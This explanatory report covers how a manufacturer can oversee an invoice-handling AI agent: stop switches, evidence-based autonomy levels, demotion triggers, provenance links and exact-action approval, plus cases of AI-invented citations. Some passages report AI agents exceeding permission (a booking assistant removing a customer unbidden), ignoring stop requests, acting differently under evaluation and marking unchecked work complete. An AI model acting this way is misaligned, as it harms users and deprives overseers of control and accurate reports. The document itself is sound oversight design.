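Rollback needs a saved copy of the old state, a tested command to restore it, someone with permission to run that command, and enough time before the effects spread. Restoring a supplier's old account number takes seconds, but it does not recover money already sent to the new account. The 48-hour hold on the first payment allows time to restore the number before the money is sent. The procedure also has to find everything that has used the wrong number, including queued payments to other branches.

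An agent may be unable to undo a change it has made. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The manufacturer's staff should therefore be able to run a rollback without the agent. They may also need to roll back the agent itself, and the agencies recommend keeping earlier versions known to behave well.

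A stop switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, because a message asking it to stop is only another prompt, which it may not follow. The switch should withdraw the agent's credentials, make the policy engine refuse new calls and hold queued payments. If only the model were shut down, the payment system could still send that night's payments. Separate switches for bank details, payments and the whole agent would let a clerk stop one activity without stopping everything.

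Feng and colleagues leave open how to design an emergency off-switch. Some stops can be automatic. ExxonMobil limits how many times its data-repair system can loop, and the agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. The manufacturer should rehearse a manual stop and measure the time from the stop to the last tool call that gets through.

### Promotion on evidence

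*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows, starts its agents at a cautious level. They can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but need approval to write elsewhere or submit a workflow. Before allowing an action such as resubmitting a repaired job without approval, the developers would require evidence that the agent does it reliably without human correction. By that standard, if a clerk quietly fixes a digit in the invoice agent's draft, the draft counts as a failure even though the final account number is right.

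*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets a level for each skill. An agent cannot promote itself, and promotion above the entry level requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists further conditions a company might set, such as a minimum observation period, stress tests, no critical violations and value limits that rise in stages. It also separates evidence of good analysis from evidence of safe execution. For example, thousands of correct invoice matches would be weak evidence that an agent can change a bank account safely.

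*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes a design for agents that repair networks, in which promotion depends partly on how often people override the agent. The override rate is risky to use alone because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop reading.

Khan and Kumar K S (October 2026), in *Soei*, proposed an unusually explicit scheme that sets an evidence requirement for each autonomy level of a coding agent. A claim of completed work counts as verified if an independent check ran after the last edit, and as contested if a check failed.

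| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, suggest | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
| L1, assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | Approve edits | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the user on how much work came back unchecked |
| L2, verified edit | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Review unverified or contested work | Every claim verified or flagged, unchecked work within a target, and no leaked credentials |
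| L3, multi-agent autonomy | Run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | Exact file versions traced at every hand-off, verified claims above a target on a standard task set, and alerts for contested claims |
| L4, unattended delivery | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Set policy and review audits | A signed record of each product's origin, completion confirmed against known answers, a replayable record, and automatic withdrawal if results worsen |

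An agent would receive a level for one class of task and would lose it automatically if repeated tests or live results crossed a threshold. This could happen, for example, if a model upgrade led the agent to hand back more unchecked work.

So far the levels are only a proposal. Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that records what agents did, and ran it on 45 sessions from one developer using one product. The prototype cannot grant or withdraw a level, and the standard task set does not exist yet. It detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. In the recorded sessions, about 42% of the to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing were backed by a check, compared with the proposed target of 95% for L3.

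### What a clean record supports

After a large number of actions, *n*, without a failure, Lonkar's formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A record of 3,000 actions without a failure therefore supports a rate below 0.1%.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If reviewers detect only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes

*p* < 3 / (*n* × *d*).

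Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, the same 3,000 actions support only about 0.74%. The table applies the formula to changes of bank details, at the illustrative 150 a month.

| Catch rate | Bound after 600 clean changes | Bound after 3,000 | Clean changes needed to support 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3,000 (20 months) |
| 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 6,000 (over 3 years) |
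| 13.6% | 3.7% | 0.74% | 22,000 (12 years) |

When the manufacturer reconsiders this level in May 2027, it will have about 600 changes to review. Even if all of them appear clean, with a catch rate of 50% the failure rate could still be 1%. With €60,000 at risk, each change made without approval would then carry an expected loss of €600, so the approval requirement should stay.

Only actions that someone examined count towards *n*. A clerk who checks 50 random invoice matches a week needs 60 weeks to reach 3,000, even though the agent makes thousands of matches every month. The company learns of some failures without a reviewer, such as when an unpaid supplier complains. It can include that evidence if it leaves out recent months, for which complaints may still arrive.

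The calculation also assumes that actions are independent, the work stays the same and the model stays the same. Each assumption can easily fail:

- If the 3,000 changes came in 300 batches of ten nearly identical requests, they might be worth only about 300 independent ones, which would support a rate of 1%.
- Fraudsters may send more false requests once they learn that nobody phones suppliers any more.
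- A vendor may replace the model halfway through the count.

The assumption about the model is the hardest to satisfy because few vendors are likely to leave a model unchanged for 20 months. The manufacturer may therefore never collect enough evidence on a rare action, such as a change of bank details, under one version. Small payments are better candidates for promotion because the manufacturer could examine 3,000 of them within weeks.

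### When to withdraw a level

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* does not assume that old observations still apply after a change, and does not let expired evidence support a promotion. The same reasoning suggests five triggers for lowering the invoice agent's levels. The examples are illustrative.

| Trigger | What is wrong with the old evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model version | It describes a different model | Return to the starting level, rerun saved cases and begin a new count |
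| New tools | It does not cover new combinations, such as editing a phone number and then an account | Block the new tool until someone has reviewed the sequences it makes possible |
| A changed task mix | It lacks the new cases, such as 400 foreign suppliers after a takeover | Require approval for the new cases and keep the level for the old ones |
| A serious incident | It failed to predict a large loss | Stop that kind of action at once and restore the level only after finding the cause |
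| A falling catch rate | Some of its clean results may be missed failures | Recalculate the bound, reduce reviewers' workload and add an independent check |

Returning to the starting level after every model update takes a lot of staff time. Rerunning saved requests on the new version reduces that time, because staff can quickly compare hundreds of old decisions with new ones. This can show that the new model is worse on familiar work, but saved cases can't include kinds of fraud that haven't appeared yet. Tests on a copy of the accounts are similarly limited, since their results apply to the live system only as far as the two are alike.

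Demotion also has to leave staff with a workload they can handle. Suppose one bad payment sent all small payments, about 8,000 a month, back to clerks for approval. The extra load would probably lower the clerks' catch rate, the share of bad payments they spot. It would be safer to lower the daily cap on automatic payments and check a larger random sample of them. For the same reason, a falling catch rate doesn't justify sending reviewers more requests.

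*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* limits disruption by demoting the agent only in the category where failures exceed a threshold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* suggests cool-down periods so that an agent near a threshold does not keep switching between levels. Both allow demotion without waiting for the kind of evidence that promotion requires, which seems right because delay does more harm when the agent is already failing.

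### Who may change a level

The agent must not be able to raise its own autonomy level. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges and have designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. The performance figures used to justify a promotion should come from the payment system, not from the agent's own reports.

It should be easier for people to lower a level than to raise it. At the manufacturer, any clerk could pause an action, but raising its level would require a proposal from the action's owner and approval from the finance director, who is not judged on how quickly invoices go out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes organisation-wide settings that individual projects cannot override. Such settings would stop a busy department from raising its own limits at the end of the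 year.

There will probably be pressure to raise the autonomy level too soon, because the savings appear every month and the losses only rarely. Dropping the ten-minute review of 150 changes would free 25 hours a month. A manager can report those hours but has no comparable figure for the frauds the review prevented.

The count can also mislead if a manager restarts it after each failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, but with enough restarts it will eventually pass. The manufacturer should fix the number of actions in advance, keep every failure in the total, and start again only after changing the agent.

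The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This makes more sense as advice on where to begin than as a permanent limit, because the same guidance recommends human approval before high-impact actions and a gradual increase in autonomy, which would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. Taken literally, the advice would keep the invoice agent away from bank details.

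### Certificates from an outside body

An outside body would face less of this pressure. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised submission. A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster process if the change was minor.

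A certificate could help the manufacturer compare products, and other companies' software could read it before working with the agent. But Feng and colleagues offer only a design, and their suggested test of autonomy mostly measures capability. An issuer would find it especially hard to prove that an agent never exceeds its level, because tests can miss rare behaviour and, as the agencies warn, agents may behave differently when evaluated.

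The manufacturer also could not tell from a certified level how often the agent fails. Feng and colleagues themselves observe that an L4 agent which needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as an L5 agent that completes it alone. The certificate would cover the developer's tested set-up, but the manufacturer connects the agent to its own tools, suppliers and payment rules, and each new connection might require a renewal. An issuer that depends on developers' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

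The controls around an agent are probably easier to certify than its behaviour. An outside examiner could try to change a bank account without the clerk's entry, exceed the daily cap or use an expired credential, and report whether the policy engine blocked each attempt. The result would still expire when the rules or connections changed, but not automatically when the model was replaced. The manufacturer could commission that examination without waiting for a certification scheme.

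## Linking AI output and actions to sources a person has reviewed

An outside examiner can confirm that the payment system blocks changes to a bank account without a clerk's entry. To judge whether the clerk had good grounds for that entry, the examiner needs the evidence links behind it.

### Three different reviews

Suppose the invoice agent tells a supplier that it has deducted 2% because the contract allows a discount for payment within 14 days. The contract is a reviewed source, since the company's lawyer has checked it and accepted it as current. A clerk has read and approved the message, but nobody has compared it with the discount clause. That clause allows the discount only on orders above €10,000, and this order was for €4,000 (illustrative figures).

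"A person reviewed it" can therefore mean that someone checked the source, checked the output, or checked that the source supports the output. The lawyer's check guards against an outdated contract, and the clerk's guards against a wrong recipient or a rude tone. Only comparing the two texts would have caught the missing condition. Comparison alone isn't enough, though, because an account number copied from a forged letter will still match the letter.

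A log of what the agent read doesn't show whether those sources support its output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it. The invoice agent's message would still be wrong even if the log showed that the agent opened the contract just before writing it.

### From registered source to reviewed claim

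There is no single accepted protocol for making these links. Wang and colleagues list a unified record format among the open problems, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field lacks a common framework that works across systems. The six steps below combine parts of several proposals, most of them written for research agents.

The company first registers its sources. Each entry lists an owner, a version, an expiry date and the use for which the owner accepted the document. The use matters because a company can accept a supplier's letter as evidence of the request it contains but not as proof of who owns an account. The entry also holds a content hash, a short code computed from the file. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that records every file its agent produces, uses these codes because changing even one character of a file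 changes its code.

Next, software splits the agent's output into claims that someone can check separately. The message about the discount contains at least three: the contract offers 2%, this order qualifies, and the company paid within 14 days. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each record contains one claim but may cite several places. A claim that two documents disagree has to cite both, so "the invoice exceeds the agreed price" must cite the invoice line and the contract price.

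The third step links each claim to a source passage. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) searches for candidate passages, scores them on shared words and similar meaning, and gives the reviewer a small set for each claim. A similar passage may not support the claim, since a clause that forbids a deduction closely resembles one that permits it. *TRACER* (2026) requires the quoted passage to match the source character for character, which rules out invented quotations. It also labels how the claim relates to the passage, for example as a quotation, a summary or an inference. Inferences take a reviewer longer to check than quotations.

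The next step is to check whether the evidence supports the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses an ordinary program where it can, for instance to look up whether a tool call succeeded. Otherwise, a separate model call receives the claim and the cited passage, without the first agent's conversation, and judges whether the passage fully supports the claim. Skipping this check would be risky. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research systems.

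A named reviewer then accepts, rejects or rewords the claim. The record should list this decision separately from the program's result, so that nobody mistakes an automated pass for a person's judgement. A claim the reviewer never opened stays unreviewed, regardless of how long it was on the screen.

The system reopens a claim when its source changes or expires. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old claim in the log and adds a new verdict to it. An auditor can then see, for example, that a payment in March was based on a claim the company accepted at the time and withdrew in May.

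### The fields of one link

Yin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a 4.2-percentage-point accuracy gain from a new method when the experiment log shows a smaller gain. In an ordinary log, a reviewer would have to find the mistake among hundreds of recorded steps. In their proposed format, the claim is a separate record that points to the row and value in the experiment log. A checking program marks the claim "unsupported" and stores both the claimed and the actual figure. A reviewer can then search for all claims marked "unsupported" or "contradicted" without reading the rest.

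The link below adapts that idea to the invoice agent. All its details are illustrative.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The supplier's letter asks for future payments to go to the account ending 4417 |
| Used in | Draft change 118 to the supplier's record |
| Source and version | Letter of 8 February 2027, version 1 |
| Accepted use | Evidence of what the letter requests, not of who owns the account |
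| Content hash | 9f3a…c21e |
| Passage | Page 1, second paragraph, with its exact words |
| Relation | Supports, by quotation |
| Checker and result | Number-matching program, version 2.1: all digits match |
| Reviewer and decision | A named clerk in accounts payable: accepted |
| Time | 9 February 2027, 10:42 |
| Status | Supported; reopen if the supplier sends another letter |

The hash identifies the file, and without it nobody could tell whether the quoted words came from the current contract or last year's. Including the passage can save the clerk or a reviewer from reading a 60-page contract to find one price.

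### A common language for links

A company that wants other systems to read its links can describe them with PROV, a general model for recording where things came from. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a particular version of a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV's "agent" is broader than an AI agent and also covers a clerk or a company.

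For draft change 118, the letter and the draft are entities in PROV, and preparing the draft is an activity. The activity "used" the letter and "was associated with" the invoice agent, and the draft "was generated by" the activity. The agent "acted on behalf of" the head of accounts payable, who under W3C's definition retains some responsibility for the result. A new version of the contract would be a new entity, recorded as a revision of the old one.

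These relations don't show that the letter supports the draft. W3C warns that a product doesn't always derive from everything used in making it, and gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. Even derivation doesn't prove support, because a summary that misstates a contract still derives from it.

Rasheed and colleagues therefore add four typed links between evidence and claims: "supports", "contradicts", "refines" and "prerequisite". PROV allows such additions, and Yin and colleagues describe how their own records could be exported to it. But if two companies define "supports" differently, their systems can exchange a link that means something different in each. PROV provides a shared structure, but a new standard would have to define most of the terms that reviewers care about.

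### When one agent relies on another's claim

Soei, the scheme that Khan and Kumar K S propose for coding agents, links claims of finished work to checks instead of passages. It marks each claim as verified, unverified or contested. Under the formal rules, a claim is verified only if its linked check passes and covers the files the agent produced. Any later edit returns the work to "claimed done". Khan and Kumar K S state that "verified" doesn't mean the code is correct.

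In sessions recorded from one developer, an estimated 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents mostly checked their work by running what they had changed. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks.

The scheme also ranks reports above observations as evidence of someone's intentions, and below them as evidence of the state of the world. This works well for invoices. If a clerk explains that "sort out this supplier's account" meant the unpaid invoices, her explanation should outweigh what a program inferred from her earlier clicks. If the invoice agent reports that it paid an invoice, the bank's record should outweigh the report.

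Claims are harder to trace when they pass from one session to another. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read files that the other had written, a median of 8.8 days earlier. A rule that looked for sessions starting within ten minutes of another's end found only six of the pairs. Their design would record a hash of a file's content whenever an agent writes or reads it, so that comparing the hashes shows whether the second session read the version the first one wrote. Their prototype so far identifies a file only by a hash of its location, so it can link two sessions wrongly if something else overwrote the file in between. For example, an invoice agent that opens "contract.pdf" in March may be reading a different contract from the one another agent cited in February.

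A claim linked to the right file can still lose its evidence when agents pass it along. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies five checks to each agent's output. The output must contain a readable claim, the same support status that the agent received, the same source, the same evidence, and a history that matches the current stage. The resulting score covers one hand-over at a time. As a hypothetical example, if each of four hand-overs preserved everything in 95% of cases and the failures were independent, about 81% of claims would reach the end intact.

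The same paper has a category for claims that gain content as they pass between agents. For example, one agent reports that the contract allows a discount for early payment, and the next writes that it allows a 2% discount on all orders. The old link still looks relevant because the second version contains the first, but it doesn't cover the addition. A reworded claim should go through the support test again.

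### "AI-confirmed" and "human-confirmed"

A small German research project, F(AI)²R, publishes a record of how a person and AI agents wrote a paper together. The human author, Florian Krebs, works at a research centre of DLR, the German aerospace agency, and logs his own part separately in F(AI)²R's *User contributions*. Each claim in the paper has a status, such as "ai-confirmed" or "human-confirmed". Under F(AI)²R's *Human–AI collaboration process*, only the human author decides when a claim moves from "ai-confirmed" to "human-confirmed".

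F(AI)²R lists 21 of the 37 claims as human-confirmed, five as ai-confirmed, two as needing research and nine as "source-vendored", a label that suggests the project has stored a copy of the source. If both kinds of confirmation were simply labelled "confirmed", a reader could not tell which five of the 26 confirmed claims had only an AI's approval.

When Krebs and an AI agent dispute a fact, the project requires each to record a position with a quoted source. The paper then reports both positions, and the record links them as contradictory claims. At the manufacturer, a clerk who overrules the agent's reading of a contract could do the same, so the lawyer could compare both passages.

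F(AI)²R's *Provenance verification* (2026), a note that an AI agent wrote under Krebs's direction, acknowledges that the record cannot show whether a source supports a claim, or whether the human reader studied the source carefully or only skimmed the abstract. At the time, 27 of the 51 registered sources had no claims citing them, and no software enforced the project's rules.

Another weakness is that the planned rules allow each claim only one status, although whether a source is stored and whether a person has confirmed the claim are separate facts. A reader cannot tell whether Krebs has also confirmed the nine "source-vendored" claims. The manufacturer would do better to record the state of the source, the result of the support test and the reviewer's decision in separate fields, one for each of the three kinds of review.

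### Approving an exact action

An action needs to be specified as precisely as a claim. If a clerk approves "update this supplier's bank details" and the agent then fills in the account number, the clerk has approved the change before anyone specified the number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that several widely used approval mechanisms, including ChatGPT Actions and a function in the agent toolkit LangChain, tie approval to the tool instead of the literal command. *Never the Number* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that a confirmed intention must lead to exactly one effect. Under this rule, a model may influence which action it proposes, but not what the system executes after confirmation.

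Payment law already contains a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of an EU regulation for banks and other payment firms, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says that the regulation doesn't prescribe how to identify the payee and that an account number can be used. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees. Read literally, that rule wouldn't stop someone from increasing one payee's amount and reducing another's by the same sum, so a company should fix each amount as well.

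AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a specification for shopping agents, ties the user's approval to a content hash of the exact purchase. The merchant checks the hash before completing the sale, and anyone settling a later dispute recomputes it. A language model must not run the approval screen, because an agent could then display one purchase and submit another. The specification covers customer payments, but the same technique can be applied to a manufacturer's edits to its supplier records.

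AP2 also lets the user approve limits in advance and leave the agent to buy within them. The manufacturer already does this for payments up to €1,200. For changes of bank details, a person should approve the exact change, because there is no sensible range of acceptable account numbers.

Exact matching can be too strict if software compares raw text. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting. In it, a strict rule compared agents' calls with the proposed action and rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the right tool. An automated classification attributed 357 of the rejections to differences in representation alone, 59 to changed values and 17 to changed targets, although a human audit found mistakes in the classification. If a space in an account number caused an approval to lapse, clerks would get annoyed and learn to approve again without looking.

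The remedy is to put the details into one standard form before computing the hash. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires this because an approval may pass through several systems that rewrite the data, and the approval may need checking months later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids much of the problem by freezing the complete call when it reaches the approval gate and running that frozen call after approval, so the agent cannot recreate it differently.

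### A change of bank details, worked through

In this illustrative example, a supplier's letter arrives by email on 8 February, requesting payment into a new account ending 4417. The contract sets out who may request such a change. A clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file and asks the person who answers to read out the new account number, because a distracted bookkeeper might just say yes if the clerk read it out. Each source supports a different claim: the letter shows what was requested, the contract shows who may request it, and the call shows whether the supplier gives the same account number.

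| Source | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter, version 1 | The letter requests payment to the account ending 4417 | Whether the supplier sent it |
| Contract, version 3, clause 14 | The supplier's finance director must request changes in writing | Whether the signature is genuine |
| Call-back record | Someone on the known number read out the same account number | Whether that person had authority |

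A single claim that "the supplier confirmed the new account", linked to all three sources, would hide these gaps. The agent could also honestly make that claim before the phone call, based on the letter alone.

The approval request contains the supplier's record number, the old and new account numbers, every branch that uses the record, the start date, the 48-hour hold on the first payment, and the hashes of the three sources. Ordinary software puts these details into a standard form, computes a hash of the whole request and shows the details to the clerk. A second employee checks the account name with the bank. Both employees attach their results to the same request hash, so the phone call and the bank check must apply to the same account.

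That afternoon a second letter arrives with an apology for a typing error and new last four digits, 4471. The invoice agent revises its draft, which changes the request's hash, so both results lapse and the clerk has to phone again. A fraudster who had seen the first letter could send such a correction, and a clerk working from memory might well accept the two swapped digits as harmless.

Some changes should cancel the approval even if the new account number stays the same. A new branch may have joined the shared record since the morning, or a colleague may have changed the old account number. A frozen call doesn't detect such changes by itself, because it preserves what was true when the agent made the request. Just before execution, the system should compare the live record and the current source versions with those in the request. The approval should also work only once and expire after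 a day. Otherwise someone could reuse it in June to restore an account that the supplier had closed in April.

### What linking costs

Dividing text into claims takes judgement. A program could treat "The contract allows a 2% discount on orders above €10,000" as one claim, or split it into a discount of 2% and a threshold of €10,000. The smaller claims are easier to check, but both can be true while the original sentence is false, for example if the threshold belongs to a different discount, so a condition should stay with the statement it limits.

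The choice also affects the numbers a company reports. Rasheed and colleagues define coverage as

coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims.

If eight of ten claims have links, coverage is 80%. Splitting each linked claim in two raises coverage to 89% without adding evidence. Audit effort, measured as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a sampled claim, seems harder to manipulate. It also tests whether the links save anyone time, which is their purpose.

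As an illustration, 10,000 invoices a month with six claims each would produce 60,000 links, and clerks who spent half a minute on each link would need 500 hours. The 150 changes of bank details would produce 900 links and take 7.5 hours. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection about cost by pointing out that automated checks take milliseconds per claim and that checking text manually afterwards can cost more than producing it. They also cite systems in which storing an agent's knowledge as a graph reduced costs or improved answers. Those systems used graphs to help agents solve tasks, so they are weak evidence about the cost of having people review links.

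The clerk who reviews a message about late delivery may not have permission to read the whole contract, which contains confidential prices. Showing the clerk only the relevant clause is risky because an exception elsewhere in the contract might change its meaning. Instead, someone with full access should check that the contract supports the claim, and the clerk should see that person's name and decision. If nobody with access has checked, the claim should remain unverified for everyone. Hashes can also expose confidential data, because an outsider could recover a short value such as an account number by hashing every possibility. Hashing the whole request together with a secret random value prevents this.

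A reviewed source can also go out of date without the file changing. If the parties end a contract by separate letter, the contract file and its hash stay the same, so each source needs an owner and an expiry date as well as a hash. Conversely, a new version that changes only the page numbers can reopen hundreds of claims. Software can move claims whose cited passage is unchanged to the back of the queue, but it shouldn't clear them automatically, because a new clause on another page may override the cited one.

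If a lawyer decides that the agent misread the discount clause, reopening that one claim may not be enough. The manufacturer may have used the clause to calculate 400 payments, and someone has to find them all. *Provenance verification* notes that F(AI)²R can record that two claims contradict each other but not that one depends on another, so corrections are difficult to pass on to dependent claims. The manufacturer's records need to include these dependencies from the start, so that staff can list the payments that relied on the withdrawn claim, even if they can't get the money back.

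### Which outputs deserve full links

Full linking, with a person checking the support for each claim, makes sense where a false claim could cause a large or irreversible loss or affect someone's legal rights. For the invoice agent, that covers changes to bank details, statements to suppliers about what a contract says, and advice to reject an invoice or suspend a supplier. Such advice involves no payment, but a manager is likely to act on it.

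Routine invoice matches need less review. The software can automatically store the versions of the invoice and purchase order it used, along with the lines it compared, and clerks can check these links for the 50 matches they already sample each week. Most of these comparisons involve numbers in fixed fields, so an ordinary program can test whether the linked lines support the match with little computation. Yin and colleagues similarly expect reviewers to inspect a few high-risk claims instead of replaying a whole run.

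Greetings, layout changes and rough drafts that a person will rewrite from the documents do not need links. Links also cannot settle a judgement, such as whether a supplier had a good excuse for a late delivery. The agent can link the delivery date and the supplier's explanation to their sources, but it should label its view of the excuse as opinion, because attaching a source would make that view look better supported than it is.

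## Testing whether a cited source supports the claim

Suppose the invoice agent tells a supplier that the contract allows a 2% discount for early payment, and links that sentence to a clause. The link can be faulty in five ways:

- The source does not exist. The agent cites clause 31 of a contract that has 20 clauses.
- The source exists but does not support the claim. The cited clause covers changes of bank details.
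- The source supports only part of the claim. The clause allows 2%, but only on orders above €10,000.
- The source is out of date. The parties replaced the clause in January.
- The agent attached the source afterwards. It wrote "2%" because most suppliers offer 2%, and then searched for a clause to cite.

A source attached after the claim was written can still be a correct citation. If the contract happens to allow 2%, a reader who compares the sentence with the clause will find that they agree. The comparison tests whether the source supports the claim, but not where the claim came from.

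An agent that guesses 2% and then looks for a contract clause to support it will be wrong when it repeats the guess for the next supplier, whose contract allows 1%. It may also overlook a clause that contradicts its guess, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the company had relied on the contract. Finding the source afterwards does little harm for a single true claim with a valid source, and lawyers often know a rule before they look up the authority for it.

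The manufacturer can test for this by changing the discount to 3% in a copy of the contract and running the same invoice again. If the agent still writes 2%, it did not base its answer on the clause.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on unemployment benefits. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that three days earlier the department had sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine concerned broken links in footnotes and three concerned page numbers, but none concerned whether the cited works existed.

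On 22 August a journalist asked the department about two books and an article that appeared not to exist, according to a second set of documents from DEWR (2025). Lisa Burton Crawford, the supposed author of the books, had confirmed that she never wrote them. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had used it to support a proposal that conflicted with the article's argument. Deloitte disputed this, calling the conflict "largely academic".

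Five days later the journalist reported more errors. Deloitte had quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Its citation for the case belongs to an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025). At the end of the project, staff had given AI tools the source list and draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations according to a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first letter describes a review that missed errors, but the apology suggests that staff skipped part of the review.

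The emails from DEWR include a table in which reviewers later checked each reference, but their checking was inconsistent. An ombudsman's report appears in five footnotes with the same wrong number, and the reviewers flagged three of them but marked the other two "Accurate". Their notes mostly concern titles, dates, authors and links, so a reference marked "Accurate" could still fail to support the sentence it was attached to.

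The table also lists Deloitte's replacements. Deloitte replaced one of the non-existent books with a real chapter that Crawford co-wrote. It replaced the non-existent article, supposedly about social security, with a real article by the same author about the structure of the information commissioner's office. A corrected footnote would not show whether Deloitte's staff had read the work from the start and the AI tools garbled the reference, or someone had looked for a real work to fit a finished sentence. The second explanation seems more likely for the replacement article.

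Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. DEWR describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). The department had asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

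In July 2026 the High Court in London dismissed two appeals against extradition to Romania. The judge, Sweeting (2026), added a postscript to *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* about two cases that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), acting for the Romanian authorities, had cited them to show that courts still followed an earlier House of Lords decision, *Pilecki*.

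Several people had a chance to notice. A CPS lawyer reviewed the first document before filing it on 3 June 2025. A junior barrister repeated the citations in a second document nine days later. The court missed them when it gave permission to appeal in September. In February 2026 the CPS's barristers filed a new written argument that left the cases out but did not explain why. The next day the appellants' lawyers, who had searched the usual databases, told the CPS that they could not find the cases.

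The CPS accepted that the citations had probably come from AI, but said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not checked them properly. Managers then examined 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. The CPS told the court that its barristers had not noticed the error before the appellants did, but later had to correct this because the junior barrister had raised it shortly beforehand.

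The judge decided that *Pilecki* is still binding, so the CPS's claim was right even though both cases cited for it were invented. A reviewer who knew the law would have agreed with the claim and seen little reason to look up the cases. Checking whether a claim is true is therefore a poor way to find false citations.

After a second CPS error, correcting the reference did not settle whether the source supported the claim. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a prosecutor's written record that cited a non-existent case, *R v J*, three times. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision with a similar name, but the claimant's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the record did not appear in that decision either. The court did not explain how the error arose, so AI may not have been involved. It ruled that the error made no difference because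 the question was whether the principles themselves were wrong. A court can answer that from its own knowledge of the law, but a clerk who wants to know what a contract allows has to rely on the contract.

### Counting invented sources

By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 court cases with material invented by AI (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it misses any invented case that nobody noticed. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

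The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

Some of the fall may be temporary, because Charlotin is probably still finding older cases that could raise the latest quarterly figures. The database grew by 879 cases after 17 May, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 new ones over that period, assuming cases were spread evenly through the second quarter.

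Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the errors.

### Three percentages for one report

A link holds if the source supports the whole claim. In an illustrative report with 40 claims, 36 have one link each, and 30 of those links hold.

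| Measure | Calculation | Result |
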